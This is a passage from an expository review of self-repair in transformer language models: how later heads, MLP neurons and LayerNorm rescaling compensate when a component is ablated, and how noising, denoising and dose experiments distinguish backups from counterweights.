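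Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. In the paper's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Ablating the head brings its direct effect to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The table lists other possible outcomes for the same head.

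| What later units do | ΔDE | Δlogit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Make up part of the loss | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Make up more than the loss | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 |
| Work less well without the head | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

Rushing and Nanda call the last case downstream breakage rather than negative self-repair. By contrast, removing a head that lowers the correct logit raises that logit, and if later units cancel part of the rise, the result is ordinary self-repair with a negative value.

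The formula gives a net figure, so repair and breakage can cancel out. Suppose the head with a direct effect of 0.5 also feeds a later head, which contributes 0.4 less to the logit when the first head is ablated. If a third head then contributes 0.4 more, the logit falls by 0.5 in total and the formula gives zero, even though the third head compensated for most of the ablated head's direct effect.

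### Removing whole layers: the Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a larger model and on a different task. They tested a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). For each prompt, they ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, at the last token position. They used resample ablation and averaged over 15 other prompts because single replacements gave noisy results.

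The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. To see where the difference came from, they compared the direct effect of every layer before and after each removal. In one example, when they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

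The other attention layers in these examples barely changed. They may not have used the removed layer's output, or, as McGrath and colleagues point out, the layer that compensated might also have supplied the information they needed. McGrath and colleagues say that telling these explanations apart would require experiments that remove several layers.

To go beyond examples, they defined the compensatory effect as the sum of the changes in direct effect across all later layers. Apart from the final rescaling, this is the same quantity as Rushing and Nanda's self-repair. For each attention layer, they then fitted a line that predicts the compensatory effect on a prompt from the removed layer's direct effect on that prompt. The fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92 percent of the variance. It was poor for early layers because they have almost no direct effect to lose, and for the last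 layers because few layers come after them to compensate.

The line explained 92 percent of the variance, which measures how regular the compensation was, not how complete it was. If later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the line would explain all of the variance, but 90 percent of the damage would remain. The slope measures the fraction restored, and it was below 1 for every layer past the 13th. In the middle layers, later changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

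The kind of compensation also changed with depth. When McGrath and colleagues removed earlier layers, later attention layers did much of the compensating. Compensation was most regular at layer 23, where nearly all of it came from MLPs rather than other attention layers. These MLPs had been lowering the answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the removal.

Dropout may contribute to self-repair but isn't necessary for it. This training method randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 small has backups because of dropout, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it.

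### Removing single heads on ordinary text

An attention layer is a large unit, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of the text a model processes, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text. Their main experiment ran Pythia-1B on one million tokens from the Pile, its training dataset. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. They ran similar tests on other Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-7B.

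A typical head has a substantial direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all text would mostly cover cases with little to repair. The study therefore also looked at the 2 percent of tokens on which each head's direct effect was highest. In every model family, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, since removing the heads still lowered the correct logit a little on average.

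The averages hide large differences between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for several heads in Pythia-410M. For the same head, changes later in the model might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another, where the model did better without the head. One head had a sizable direct effect on many tokens, but that effect had no clear relation to what happened when they removed the head. These data also contradict the rule that late heads are 70 percent repaired, which a reader might infer from the Hydra study.

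This unevenness makes it hard to state self-repair as a percentage. A head with a direct effect of 0.01 on some token and self-repair of 0.2 is "2,000 percent repaired", and a few such tokens can dominate an average. When Rushing and Nanda needed a percentage, they kept only the top 2 percent of tokens and counted values below 0 as 0 and values above 100 as 100. They acknowledge that both steps affect the result. For instance, three tokens with repair of −100, 0 and 100 percent average to 0, but to 33 percent if the negative value is counted as 0.

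Results from Pythia-1B also show that a positive score does not necessarily mean another unit has compensated. Some heads in the model's last layer showed self-repair, even though no attention or MLP layer comes after them, since Pythia runs each layer's MLP in parallel with its attention heads. Only the final LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream, could have produced the effect.

How much self-repair matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Rushing and Nanda argue that someone looking for a circuit usually needs to decide only whether a unit belongs in it. Units vary so much in importance that underestimating one because of self-repair will rarely change this decision, though it may if the unit is borderline or the repair is nearly complete.

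Self-repair can make a behavior look more evenly spread across components in ablation experiments than its direct effects indicate. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, self-repair shrinks the largest measured effects most. Suppose three heads have direct effects of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives a participation ratio of about 1.5. If later components restore 70 percent of the first head's contribution and none of the others', ablating each head separately will give measured effects of 0.24, 0.1 and 0.1, and the ratio will rise to about 2.5.

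### Larger and newer models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested whether self-repair on the IOI task changes with model size. They looked for heads that attend to the correct name and raise its logit, like the name movers in GPT-2 small, and set these heads' outputs to zero. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest such heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from increased contributions by other heads and MLPs, 0.32 from heads that had opposed the answer and now opposed it less, and the rest from the final rescaling. They also found repair in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024.

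To compare model sizes fairly, the experiment removed as many heads (or fractions of a head) from each model as it took to lose roughly 0.8 logits of direct effect. Removing ten heads from every model would not have been a fair comparison, because the ten strongest contributed anywhere from 1.3 to 3.7 logits, depending on the model. The table gives the results for six Pythia models on 2,000 new prompts. The last column is the share of the lost direct effect that did not reach the output.

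| Pythia model | Direct effect lost | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models did slightly better after the ablation than before it, while the larger ones recovered less than half of the loss. The heads contributed about the same amount in Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B, but a researcher using only ablation might conclude that they do nothing in Pythia-1B and matter a good deal in Pythia-12B.

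Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they left the heads running and only rounded their weights to 4-bit precision. This is evidence against the possibility that repair looked weaker in the larger models only because zero ablation did more incidental harm there. With rounding, the share of the lost direct effect that reached the output rose from 55 percent in the smallest model to 91 percent in the largest, though not steadily. Both experiments used only templated IOI sentences and one training run per model size, so the trend may not hold for other tasks or training runs.

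### Did another unit take over?

All these studies show that the total effect of removing a unit can be much smaller than its direct effect. A small effect in a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a unit contributes little. But the direct effect can also overstate a unit's importance. If a later unit always cancels most of a head's output in normal operation, the head adds little to the final answer, and the small total effect is the accurate measure.

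To test whether another unit causes the repair, an experimenter can remove the original unit and hold the suspected backup at its output from the clean run. If the backup's response was producing the repair, the damage should now appear. When Gong and colleagues did this with the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. As a control, they froze random sets of eight heads, which lowered it by 0.27 on average, but the effect varied so widely (±0.37) that some random sets may have lowered it as much as the backups did.

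The further loss was also only about half of the 1.11 logits that the backups' direct contribution had gained. This suggests, by the logic of Rushing and Nanda's formula, that other units compensated when the backups could not respond.

Gupta and colleagues' results for Pythia-1B show the same problem more clearly. After they removed the heads that copy the name, the direct contributions of the remaining heads grew by 1.1 logits, mostly because of one head. Yet holding this head at its clean output lowered the logit difference by only 0.10. When they also held two heads that suppress repeated predictions, the logit difference fell to 0.82 below its clean value, about as much as the removed heads had contributed. The suppressing heads had hardly changed in the original experiment, so they apparently responded only when the first head could not. Because the repair was itself redundant, freezing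 these heads one at a time could make each look unimportant.

In the largest model, Pythia-12B, by contrast, the other heads' contributions grew by only 0.07 logits on net, but holding 34 of the responding heads at their clean outputs caused a loss of 0.30 logits. A small net response can therefore include changes that matter to the answer, perhaps because increases in some heads offset decreases in others.

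Even when freezing a head brings the damage back, the experiment does not show what the head was doing. It may have begun to copy the name, or it may have been counteracting the name movers all along and had less to counteract once they were gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a single deletion cannot distinguish these cases, because it compares the network at only two points, with the signal and without it. Only a head that can supply the name itself would be a redundant backup.

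## What causes self-repair, and which causes imply redundancy

Two networks can show the same self-repair even though only one has a second source for the answer. Suppose one unit, the source, adds 1.0 to the answer's logit. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a later unit reads this contribution and erases part of it, subtracting 0.7. If the source is removed, the later unit has nothing left to erase, and the logit falls by 0.3, from 0.3 to 0. Now suppose instead that the later unit is a backup that adds nothing while the source works and 0.7 once the source is gone. Removing the source then also lowers the logit by 0.3, from 1.0 to 0.7.

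| | Erasure | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Logit in the clean run | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 |
| Logit without the source | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 |
| Direct effect of the source | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fall in the logit | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Self-repair | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Share of the clean logit that survives | 0% | 70% |

The direct effect, total effect and self-repair are the same in both networks. But removing the source destroys all of the behavior in the erasure network and only 30 percent of it in the backup network, so only the backup network is redundant. McGrath and colleagues describe the extreme versions, in which the later unit cancels the entire signal in the erasure network and makes up for the entire loss in the backup network. Ablating the source then changes neither network's output, which is always zero in the erasure network and always correct in the backup network.

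### Rescaling by the final LayerNorm

Some self-repair involves no later unit at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, a final LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. (Llama and many other models use a variant called RMSNorm, which has the same effect here.) If r is the final stream and w is the vector that converts it into the answer's logit, then

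logit = w·r / S.

Suppose that an experimenter ablates a head in the last layer, where no later head or MLP can respond. The stream changes by Δr, and the factor changes from S to S′. The head's direct effect changes by ΔDE = w·Δr / S, measured at the original scale. The new logit is

w·(r + Δr) / S′ = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE).

Subtracting the old logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

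Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, which equals (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE). It is positive whenever the ablation reduces the residual stream's norm and the remaining logit is above zero. For example, if the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, then self-repair is 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, so a 2 percent change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect.

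A head that strongly predicts the answer tends to write in the same direction as other units that predict it, so removing the head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The LayerNorm scaling factor fell on 91 percent of these tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation, and all of them under zero ablation. In another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect on it was positive.

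Across models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Like their other percentages, this figure is rough and depends on how they filtered and capped the data.

Rescaling isn't redundancy, because it multiplies every logit by the same positive number and so cannot change which answer leads. In the example, suppose a rival answer has a logit of 9. Ablating the head cuts the right answer's lead from 1 to 0.5. Rescaling then raises the right answer's logit by 0.19, but raises its lead by only 0.01. This may be why rescaling looks less important in studies that measure the difference between two logits. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found that rescaling never contributed more than 0.21 logits, and that it slightly increased the damage once they removed more than about 140 heads.

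### Units that stop opposing the answer

A counterweight is a unit that already opposes another unit in the clean run, and opposes it less when the other unit weakens. The later unit in the erasure network is a counterweight. McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers that behave this way, and Rushing and Nanda later looked for the individual neurons responsible.

Researchers ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M and examined the tokens on which that MLP repaired the most. On each token, they picked out the neuron whose contribution to the correct logit rose most. That neuron had usually been lowering the correct logit, and it did so less after the ablation. The layer as a whole mostly raised the correct logit, so someone who looked only at the layer's total could have missed this neuron's erasure.

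A few neurons can do much of this repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10 percent of a head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases examined. But different neurons mattered on different tokens. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 percent of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, some adding to the repair and some reducing it, so a few large changes can add up to more than the layer's net repair.

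Attention heads can also cause self-repair by counteracting other heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that lowers a token's logit if earlier layers already predict that token and it appears earlier in the text. The paper argues that this copy suppression keeps the model from being overconfident when it copies. If an experimenter ablates the head that was copying the token, the layer 10 head no longer has a prediction to suppress, so the logit falls by less than the copying head had contributed. The paper attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in one narrow task to this mechanism.

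Copy suppression can offset a loss only by as much as it was already lowering the answer, unless the suppressing heads begin to support the answer. This limit helps explain why larger Pythia models repair less. Gupta and colleagues compared models at the point where ablation had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. Weaker suppression made up for about 73 percent of the loss in Pythia-410M, but only about 10 percent in Pythia-12B. In the clean run, the suppressing heads lowered the right name's lead by 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one.

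They suggest that small models predict the right name too strongly partway through and then correct themselves. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead, as read from the intermediate layers, rose above its final value before falling back, but in the two largest it was highest at the output. Suppression and this overshoot also tended to develop together during training, which fits the explanation but doesn't establish that one causes the other.

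If they are right, much of the self-repair in Pythia-410M isn't evidence for or against redundancy. The rest is harder to classify. Gupta and colleagues call the change in all other heads and MLPs the "backup response", but this total would also include the effect of any erasing neuron that became less active. Some of the 0.51 logits of backup response that they found in GPT-2 XL may therefore come from weaker erasure.

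### Backups and iterative inference

Evidence for a true backup has to show that the answer reaches the output by another route. Gupta and colleagues found such evidence in the same GPT-2 XL experiment when they removed many of the heads that copy the right name. Based on the contributions they had measured in the clean run, the model should then have preferred the wrong name, but on average it still preferred the right one. Rescaling cannot reverse a preference, and a unit that stops opposing the right name does not add support for it, so other units must still have been supporting that name.

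Gong and colleagues tested whether a search could find the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. They first ranked the heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When they instead ranked heads by how much each one's importance grew after the three name movers were removed, the figure rose to 94 percent.

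An increase in a unit's contribution is not enough to tell a backup from a counterweight, because a rise from −0.7 to 0 is as large as a rise from 0 to 0.7. But as the previous section described, these eight heads together supported the right name both before and after the removal, so as a group they did more than stop opposing it.

Nothing removes a model's components in ordinary use, so it is unclear why training would produce backups. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks a component, which would favor networks that can work without it. Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis, under which the residual stream holds a guess at the final answer and each layer adjusts it to reduce the error. For example, several heads might be able to copy a name. The earliest would copy it and leave a signal that keeps later heads from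 doing the same. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing, and a later head copies the name instead.

Some of their experiments fit this account. They multiplied the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium by three and added it to the head's own input. The head's direct effect fell, and it fell further with larger multiples, as one would expect if the head's output depends on whether the task is already done. They also gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backup heads then began copying names, so they can do this even if they do it less in normal operation.

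But other heads in the first experiment became stronger when they received their own output. Rushing and Nanda also report, from informal observation, that later changes do not seem to compensate for the loss of heads that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated sequence. The hypothesis also doesn't fit circuits in which each step depends on an earlier one, such as the circuit where earlier heads steer the name movers away from one of the names. Rushing and Nanda present the hypothesis as speculative and suggest that it may describe only some of a model's heads.

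Even if the hypothesis is correct, it doesn't imply redundancy. Suppose the current logit is 1 when the source is present and 0 when it is absent, and a later unit closes 70 percent of the gap between that logit and some target T by adding 0.7 × (T − current logit). With T = 0, the unit subtracts 0.7 when the source is present and adds nothing when it is absent, as in the erasure network. With T = 1, it adds nothing when the source is present and 0.7 when it is absent, as in the backup network. In both cases, removing the source raises the unit's output by 0.7. The only difference is that the backup's target favors the right answer even without the source, so the backup needs information about the answer from somewhere else.

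### Varying the signal in steps

Ahmad and colleagues varied a signal in steps instead of deleting it, to find out whether later units switch on when it disappears or always respond in proportion to it. They gave four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in only one detail. The models answered "True" or "False", and the researchers kept only pairs that a model judged correctly. They measured how far the right answer's logit exceeded the wrong answer's.

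In each model, they identified one or two MLP neurons that strongly affect this verdict, which they call the core. Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the other statement of the pair. A dose λ sets the activation to

(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2.

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, so it no longer indicates which is true. A dose of −1 replaces it with its value on the other statement, so it indicates the wrong answer.

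Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses, but the experimenter does not choose them. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which is more than a full reversal, and +1.5 on the false statement, which strengthens the original signal. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose can be extreme if the two activations in a pair are close together. In this study, it reached a magnitude of 5.1.

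To measure how a later unit responds, Ahmad and colleagues combined two interventions:

1. They set the core to the same dose λ on both statements of a pair.
2. They recorded the later unit's activation on the other statement, with the dose in place.
3. They inserted that activation into the dosed run on the original statement, and measured how far the right answer's lead fell.

The fall, E(λ), is how much the later unit contributes to the right verdict at that dose. A negative value means the unit works against the right verdict. The core's dose is the same before and after the insertion, so the core's effect cancels out.

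A unit that switched on only after the signal had faded would have a flat E followed by a rise. Ahmad and colleagues propose a straight line instead:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at dose 0, and the slope γ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. If γ is negative, the contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. The paper calls units with a negative slope counterweights, whether or not they oppose the right answer in the clean run, and units with a positive slope relays.

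Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance in the new results, depending on the model.

This is good evidence that the average response is gradual. It is weaker evidence that the response is linear, because the new doses lay between the old ones and a curve through the same three points predicted the new results better than a line did. The test also averaged over hundreds of statement pairs, so the average could look gradual even if a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair. Plots for individual pairs would be useful.

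Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output also tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This supports the claim that the connection exists before any intervention, though the alignment did not predict whether a unit was a counterweight or a relay.

Rescaling explained little of the response. In the units Ahmad and colleagues checked, one from each of three models, it accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the change. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30 percent, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced the signal with an opposite one instead of deleting it. Such a replacement need not shorten the residual stream, and they say their figure does not apply to deletion.

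### Does a counterweight rule out a backup?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent self-repair is a counterweight responding as it always does. Their slopes support the claim that the response exists before the ablation. But the slope alone cannot show whether the network is redundant, as the example with the target T illustrates. Redundancy depends on the value of "own". At dose 0 the core is the same on both statements, so a later unit can favor the right answer only if it gets information by another route.

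The neuron that the paper highlights in each model fails this test. The one in Gemma, in layer 38, lowered the right answer's lead on true statements by 1.42 in the clean run. Its fitted line puts its contribution at −0.33 at dose 0, so it still lowered the lead when the core provided no information. At dose −1, it raised the lead by 0.47, as a neuron that counteracts the core would, because the core was then promoting the wrong answer. The increase therefore doesn't show that the neuron is a backup.

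However, a counterweight in the paper's sense can also be a backup in the sense used here. A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has a slope of −0.093 and an "own" value of 0.095. According to its fitted line, it contributes almost nothing in the clean run and 0.095 at dose 0, as a backup would. It is a very weak backup, since the right answer's average lead in that model is nearly 6.

The same ambiguity affects their test on GPT-2 small. They varied the signal from two of the name movers and measured the ten heads in later layers that could respond. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The paper lists five of the seven as backups. The known backup heads together support the right name even in the clean run, so a negative slope probably means that a backup head supports it more as the name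 movers weaken. These heads would then be backups that are always partly active, and the behavior would still be redundant.

Two of the remaining three heads barely responded. The third had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled the copy-suppression head. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out a unit that becomes active only after an ablation.

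### Do one or two neurons contain the verdict?

The core is one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other three models. A dose of −1 to these neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 52.7 to 56.6 percent, averaged over true and false statements. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the core carries more than half of the verdict.

That figure is easy to misread because a dose of −1 reverses the signal. Imagine a neuron that carries all of a model's information about whether a statement is true. Swapping its activation would make the model answer as if it had seen the other statement, so an average lead of 5 would become −5, a fall of 200 percent. Compared with that maximum, a fall of 53 to 57 percent suggests that the core carries a little over a quarter of the information.

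The verdict is therefore not localized in the core by the definition used here, which requires that removing the units destroy the behavior. On average, the models still favored the right answer at a dose of −1, when the core indicated the wrong one. The study also did not test whether the core would be sufficient with the rest of the network ablated. A dose of −3 reversed the average verdict in every model, but it pushed the neurons well beyond the difference that the statements naturally produce. The reversal shows that these neurons can control the answer, but other units may still carry much of the information in normal use.

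The verdict is nonetheless highly concentrated. One of Llama-3-8B's roughly 460,000 MLP neurons accounts for about a quarter of the signal. It is unclear where the rest comes from. The study covered only units whose outputs visibly promote or suppress words related to truth or falsehood, so it could have missed contributors whose outputs lack this visible effect. For the same reason, the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the whole network.

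The study is also limited to one main task and one token position, immediately before the answer. Llama's core neuron raises the logits of "true" and "yes" and lowers that of "false". It may simply transmit a result that earlier layers have computed, in which case finding it is little evidence of where the model stores the facts or compares them with the statement.

### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Later unit in the clean run | Later unit when the source carries no information | Self-repair with LayerNorm frozen | Redundant? |
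|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | none needed | none needed | disappears | no |
| Released counterweight | opposes the answer | opposes it less or does nothing | remains | no |
| Backup | usually does little or supports the answer | supports it more | remains | yes |

An experimenter can rule out rescaling by freezing the final LayerNorm's scaling factor at its value from the clean run. Any self-repair that remains must come from later units. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the factor, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change it most.

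The clean run then shows whether a later unit was opposing the answer before the ablation. If the unit acts directly on the logits, checking this needs no intervention. The unit's contribution after the ablation also matters, because a unit that opposes the answer slightly in the clean run might support it strongly once the source is ablated, which would make it a backup.

Varying the dose in steps can show whether the change is gradual. Dose 0, where the source carries no information, is the most useful point for testing redundancy. A full swap is a poor substitute because a counterweight will then support the right answer merely by opposing the source.

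Finally, the experimenter can check how much of the behavior survives in the output. This works best with a measure such as the difference between two logits, where zero means the model has no preference. The check shows whether the answer has another source, but not which unit provides it. If a third unit always added 2.0 to the erasure network's output, removing the original source would lower that output from 2.3 to 2.0. Most of the behavior would survive, even though the unit responsible for the self-repair contributed nothing to the answer.

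## Removing and restoring sets of parts

An experimenter who removes one unit at a time cannot distinguish a unit that does nothing from a unit with a working copy. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to intervene on a set of units, either by removing both copies together or by disabling nearly everything else to see what one unit can do alone.

### Noising and denoising

Patching can either remove or restore a unit's information. In noising, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts activations from the corrupted run. Denoising uses the corrupted prompt and inserts activations from the clean run. Noising one unit is a form of ablation, so it tests whether the behavior depends on that unit. Denoising one unit tests whether it can restore the behavior when the other units start with the wrong information, which is much like noising all the others at once.

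Suppose two units, A and B, pass the answer to a later unit. The later unit may need only one of them (OR), need both (AND), or add up their contributions. In the table, damage is how far the score falls from its full value of 1, and recovery is how far it rises from 0.

| How the later unit combines A and B | Damage from noising one | Recovery from denoising one | Damage from noising both |
|---|---|---|---|
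| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Addition | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

With an OR gate, noising one unit at a time suggests that neither matters. Denoising only A suggests that the behavior is localized in A, although the model also works without A. With an AND gate, noising only A suggests that A contains the behavior, although A cannot produce it without B, while denoising one unit at a time suggests that neither matters. Under addition, both experiments correctly show that each unit contributes half. Noising both units removes the behavior entirely in every case, so it shows that the behavior depends on the pair but not how the two units combine.

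Units can also form a chain, where A passes the answer to B and B passes it on. Noising either unit eliminates the behavior, and denoising either one fully restores it. Denoising A is enough because B recomputes its output from the restored A. A researcher who only denoised would mistake this chain for two copies of the answer.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AND and OR gates in a toy network. Two heads each output 1, and a later unit receives their sum, x. The later unit acts as an AND gate if it computes max(0, x − 1), and as an OR gate if it computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The heads are identical in both cases, so studying the heads alone cannot show whether they are redundant.

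### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

A circuit C is faithful if it is sufficient for the behavior, so that v(C) is near 1. It is complete if it includes everything that contributes to the behavior. The original study of the IOI circuit tested completeness by removing the same units from the circuit and from the full model. For any subset K of the circuit, the two should score about the same:

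v(C∖K) ≈ v(N∖K).

Many researchers only check whether removing the whole circuit destroys the behavior, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

Researchers define a circuit's minimality in more than one way. Hadad and colleagues give a procedure that deletes components until removing any single remaining one would make the circuit unfaithful. Other studies report the share of the network's edges that the circuit keeps.

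These standards can conflict. In the two-copies network, {A} is faithful and minimal but incomplete, because B still produces the behavior after A is removed. The pair {A, B} is faithful and complete but not minimal, because either unit can be removed without losing the behavior. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will discard one of the copies, and which one may depend only on the search order.

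Most search methods rely on noising, so they tend to miss part of each OR gate. To fix this, Chen, Yang and colleagues ran each search twice on GPT-2 small, once with noising and once with denoising, keeping the same number of edges each time. They labeled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. They then combined the two criteria to find a single circuit.

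Removing the combined circuit hurt performance more than removing a noising-only circuit with the same number of edges, so the combined circuit was more complete. The two were about equally faithful. Completeness improved most for a method that estimates each edge's effect with all other edges intact, since such a method can miss every edge of an OR gate. Repeated searches also agreed more when they used both interventions. For one method, the average number of edges that differed between two 5,000-edge IOI circuits fell by about 510.

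The share of each gate type depended on the search method. ACDC, which goes through the edges and deletes those with little effect, found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. The method based on estimated effects found far fewer OR edges. A method that trains a mask over all the edges found mostly ADDER edges and few AND or OR edges. These shares therefore reflect the search method more than how GPT-2 small works.

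The labels can also be wrong. According to the paper's analysis, a search like ACDC keeps one edge of an OR gate under noising. Denoising finds that edge too, so the edge is labeled ADDER even though it belongs to an OR gate.

A more direct test, in which the researchers removed one or two edges leading into the same unit, supports the labels on average. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage, and removing a second ADDER edge added substantially to the damage. Most OR edges into a given unit also came from heads with the same function, as expected of redundant parts, while AND edges usually came from heads with different functions.

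### When effects do not add up

The interaction between two units is the damage from removing both minus the sum of the damages from removing each alone. It is 1 − 0 = 1 for the OR gate, 1 − 2 = −1 for the AND gate, and 0 for addition. Larger sets can also have interactions that appear only when three or more units are removed together.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the difference between a single unit's damage under noising and its recovery under denoising measures how much the unit's effect depends on the rest of the network. Damage minus recovery is −1 for a unit in an OR gate and +1 for a unit in an AND gate. In GPT-2 small, the difference was negative for a name mover head, which has backups, and positive for an S-inhibition head, which works through other heads.

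The two interventions can therefore rank units very differently, depending on the corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings of attention heads on the IOI task had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when it differed more from the original. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell as low as 0.15. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the difference between damage and recovery is small when patching barely changes the activations, or when later layers respond almost linearly. So a study whose original and corrupted prompts are very similar may find little sign of redundancy even in a highly redundant network.

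Removing more units can do less damage than removing fewer. Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7. With only the circuit patched, the remaining heads apparently favored the wrong name.

There is good evidence of an OR-like interaction in the same model. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and eight backup heads together, the logit difference fell by 1.30. The effects of removing the eleven heads one at a time added up to only 0.67. For a random set of the same size, the joint effect was about equal to the sum of the individual effects, so the excess does not come just from removing many heads. But about half of the original logit difference of 2.57 remained, so other parts of the model must also support the right name.

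A positive interaction alone does not prove that a backup exists. The table shows this with two networks from the previous section, the backup network and the erasure network, whose later unit cancels 0.7 of the source's signal.

| Network | Damage from removing the source | Damage from removing the later unit | Damage from removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
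| Backup | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The interaction is the same, but the backup network is the only one in which removing both units does more damage than removing the source alone, so an experimenter should make that comparison as well. The problem also arises in practice. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured an interaction of 1.83 logits on the IOI task between the main heads that support the right name and the heads that suppress it. This was larger than the interaction between the main heads and their backups, and it fits the copy suppression described earlier.

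### When joint damage is smaller than the sum

Some researchers use the word "redundancy" for the opposite pattern, in which removing several units does less damage than the sum of the single removals. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. The units were latents, items in a dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns from a model's activations. Kendiukhov removed three latents, A, B and C, separately and in every combination, and measured the effect d on latents in a later layer. The redundancy ratio is

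R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|).

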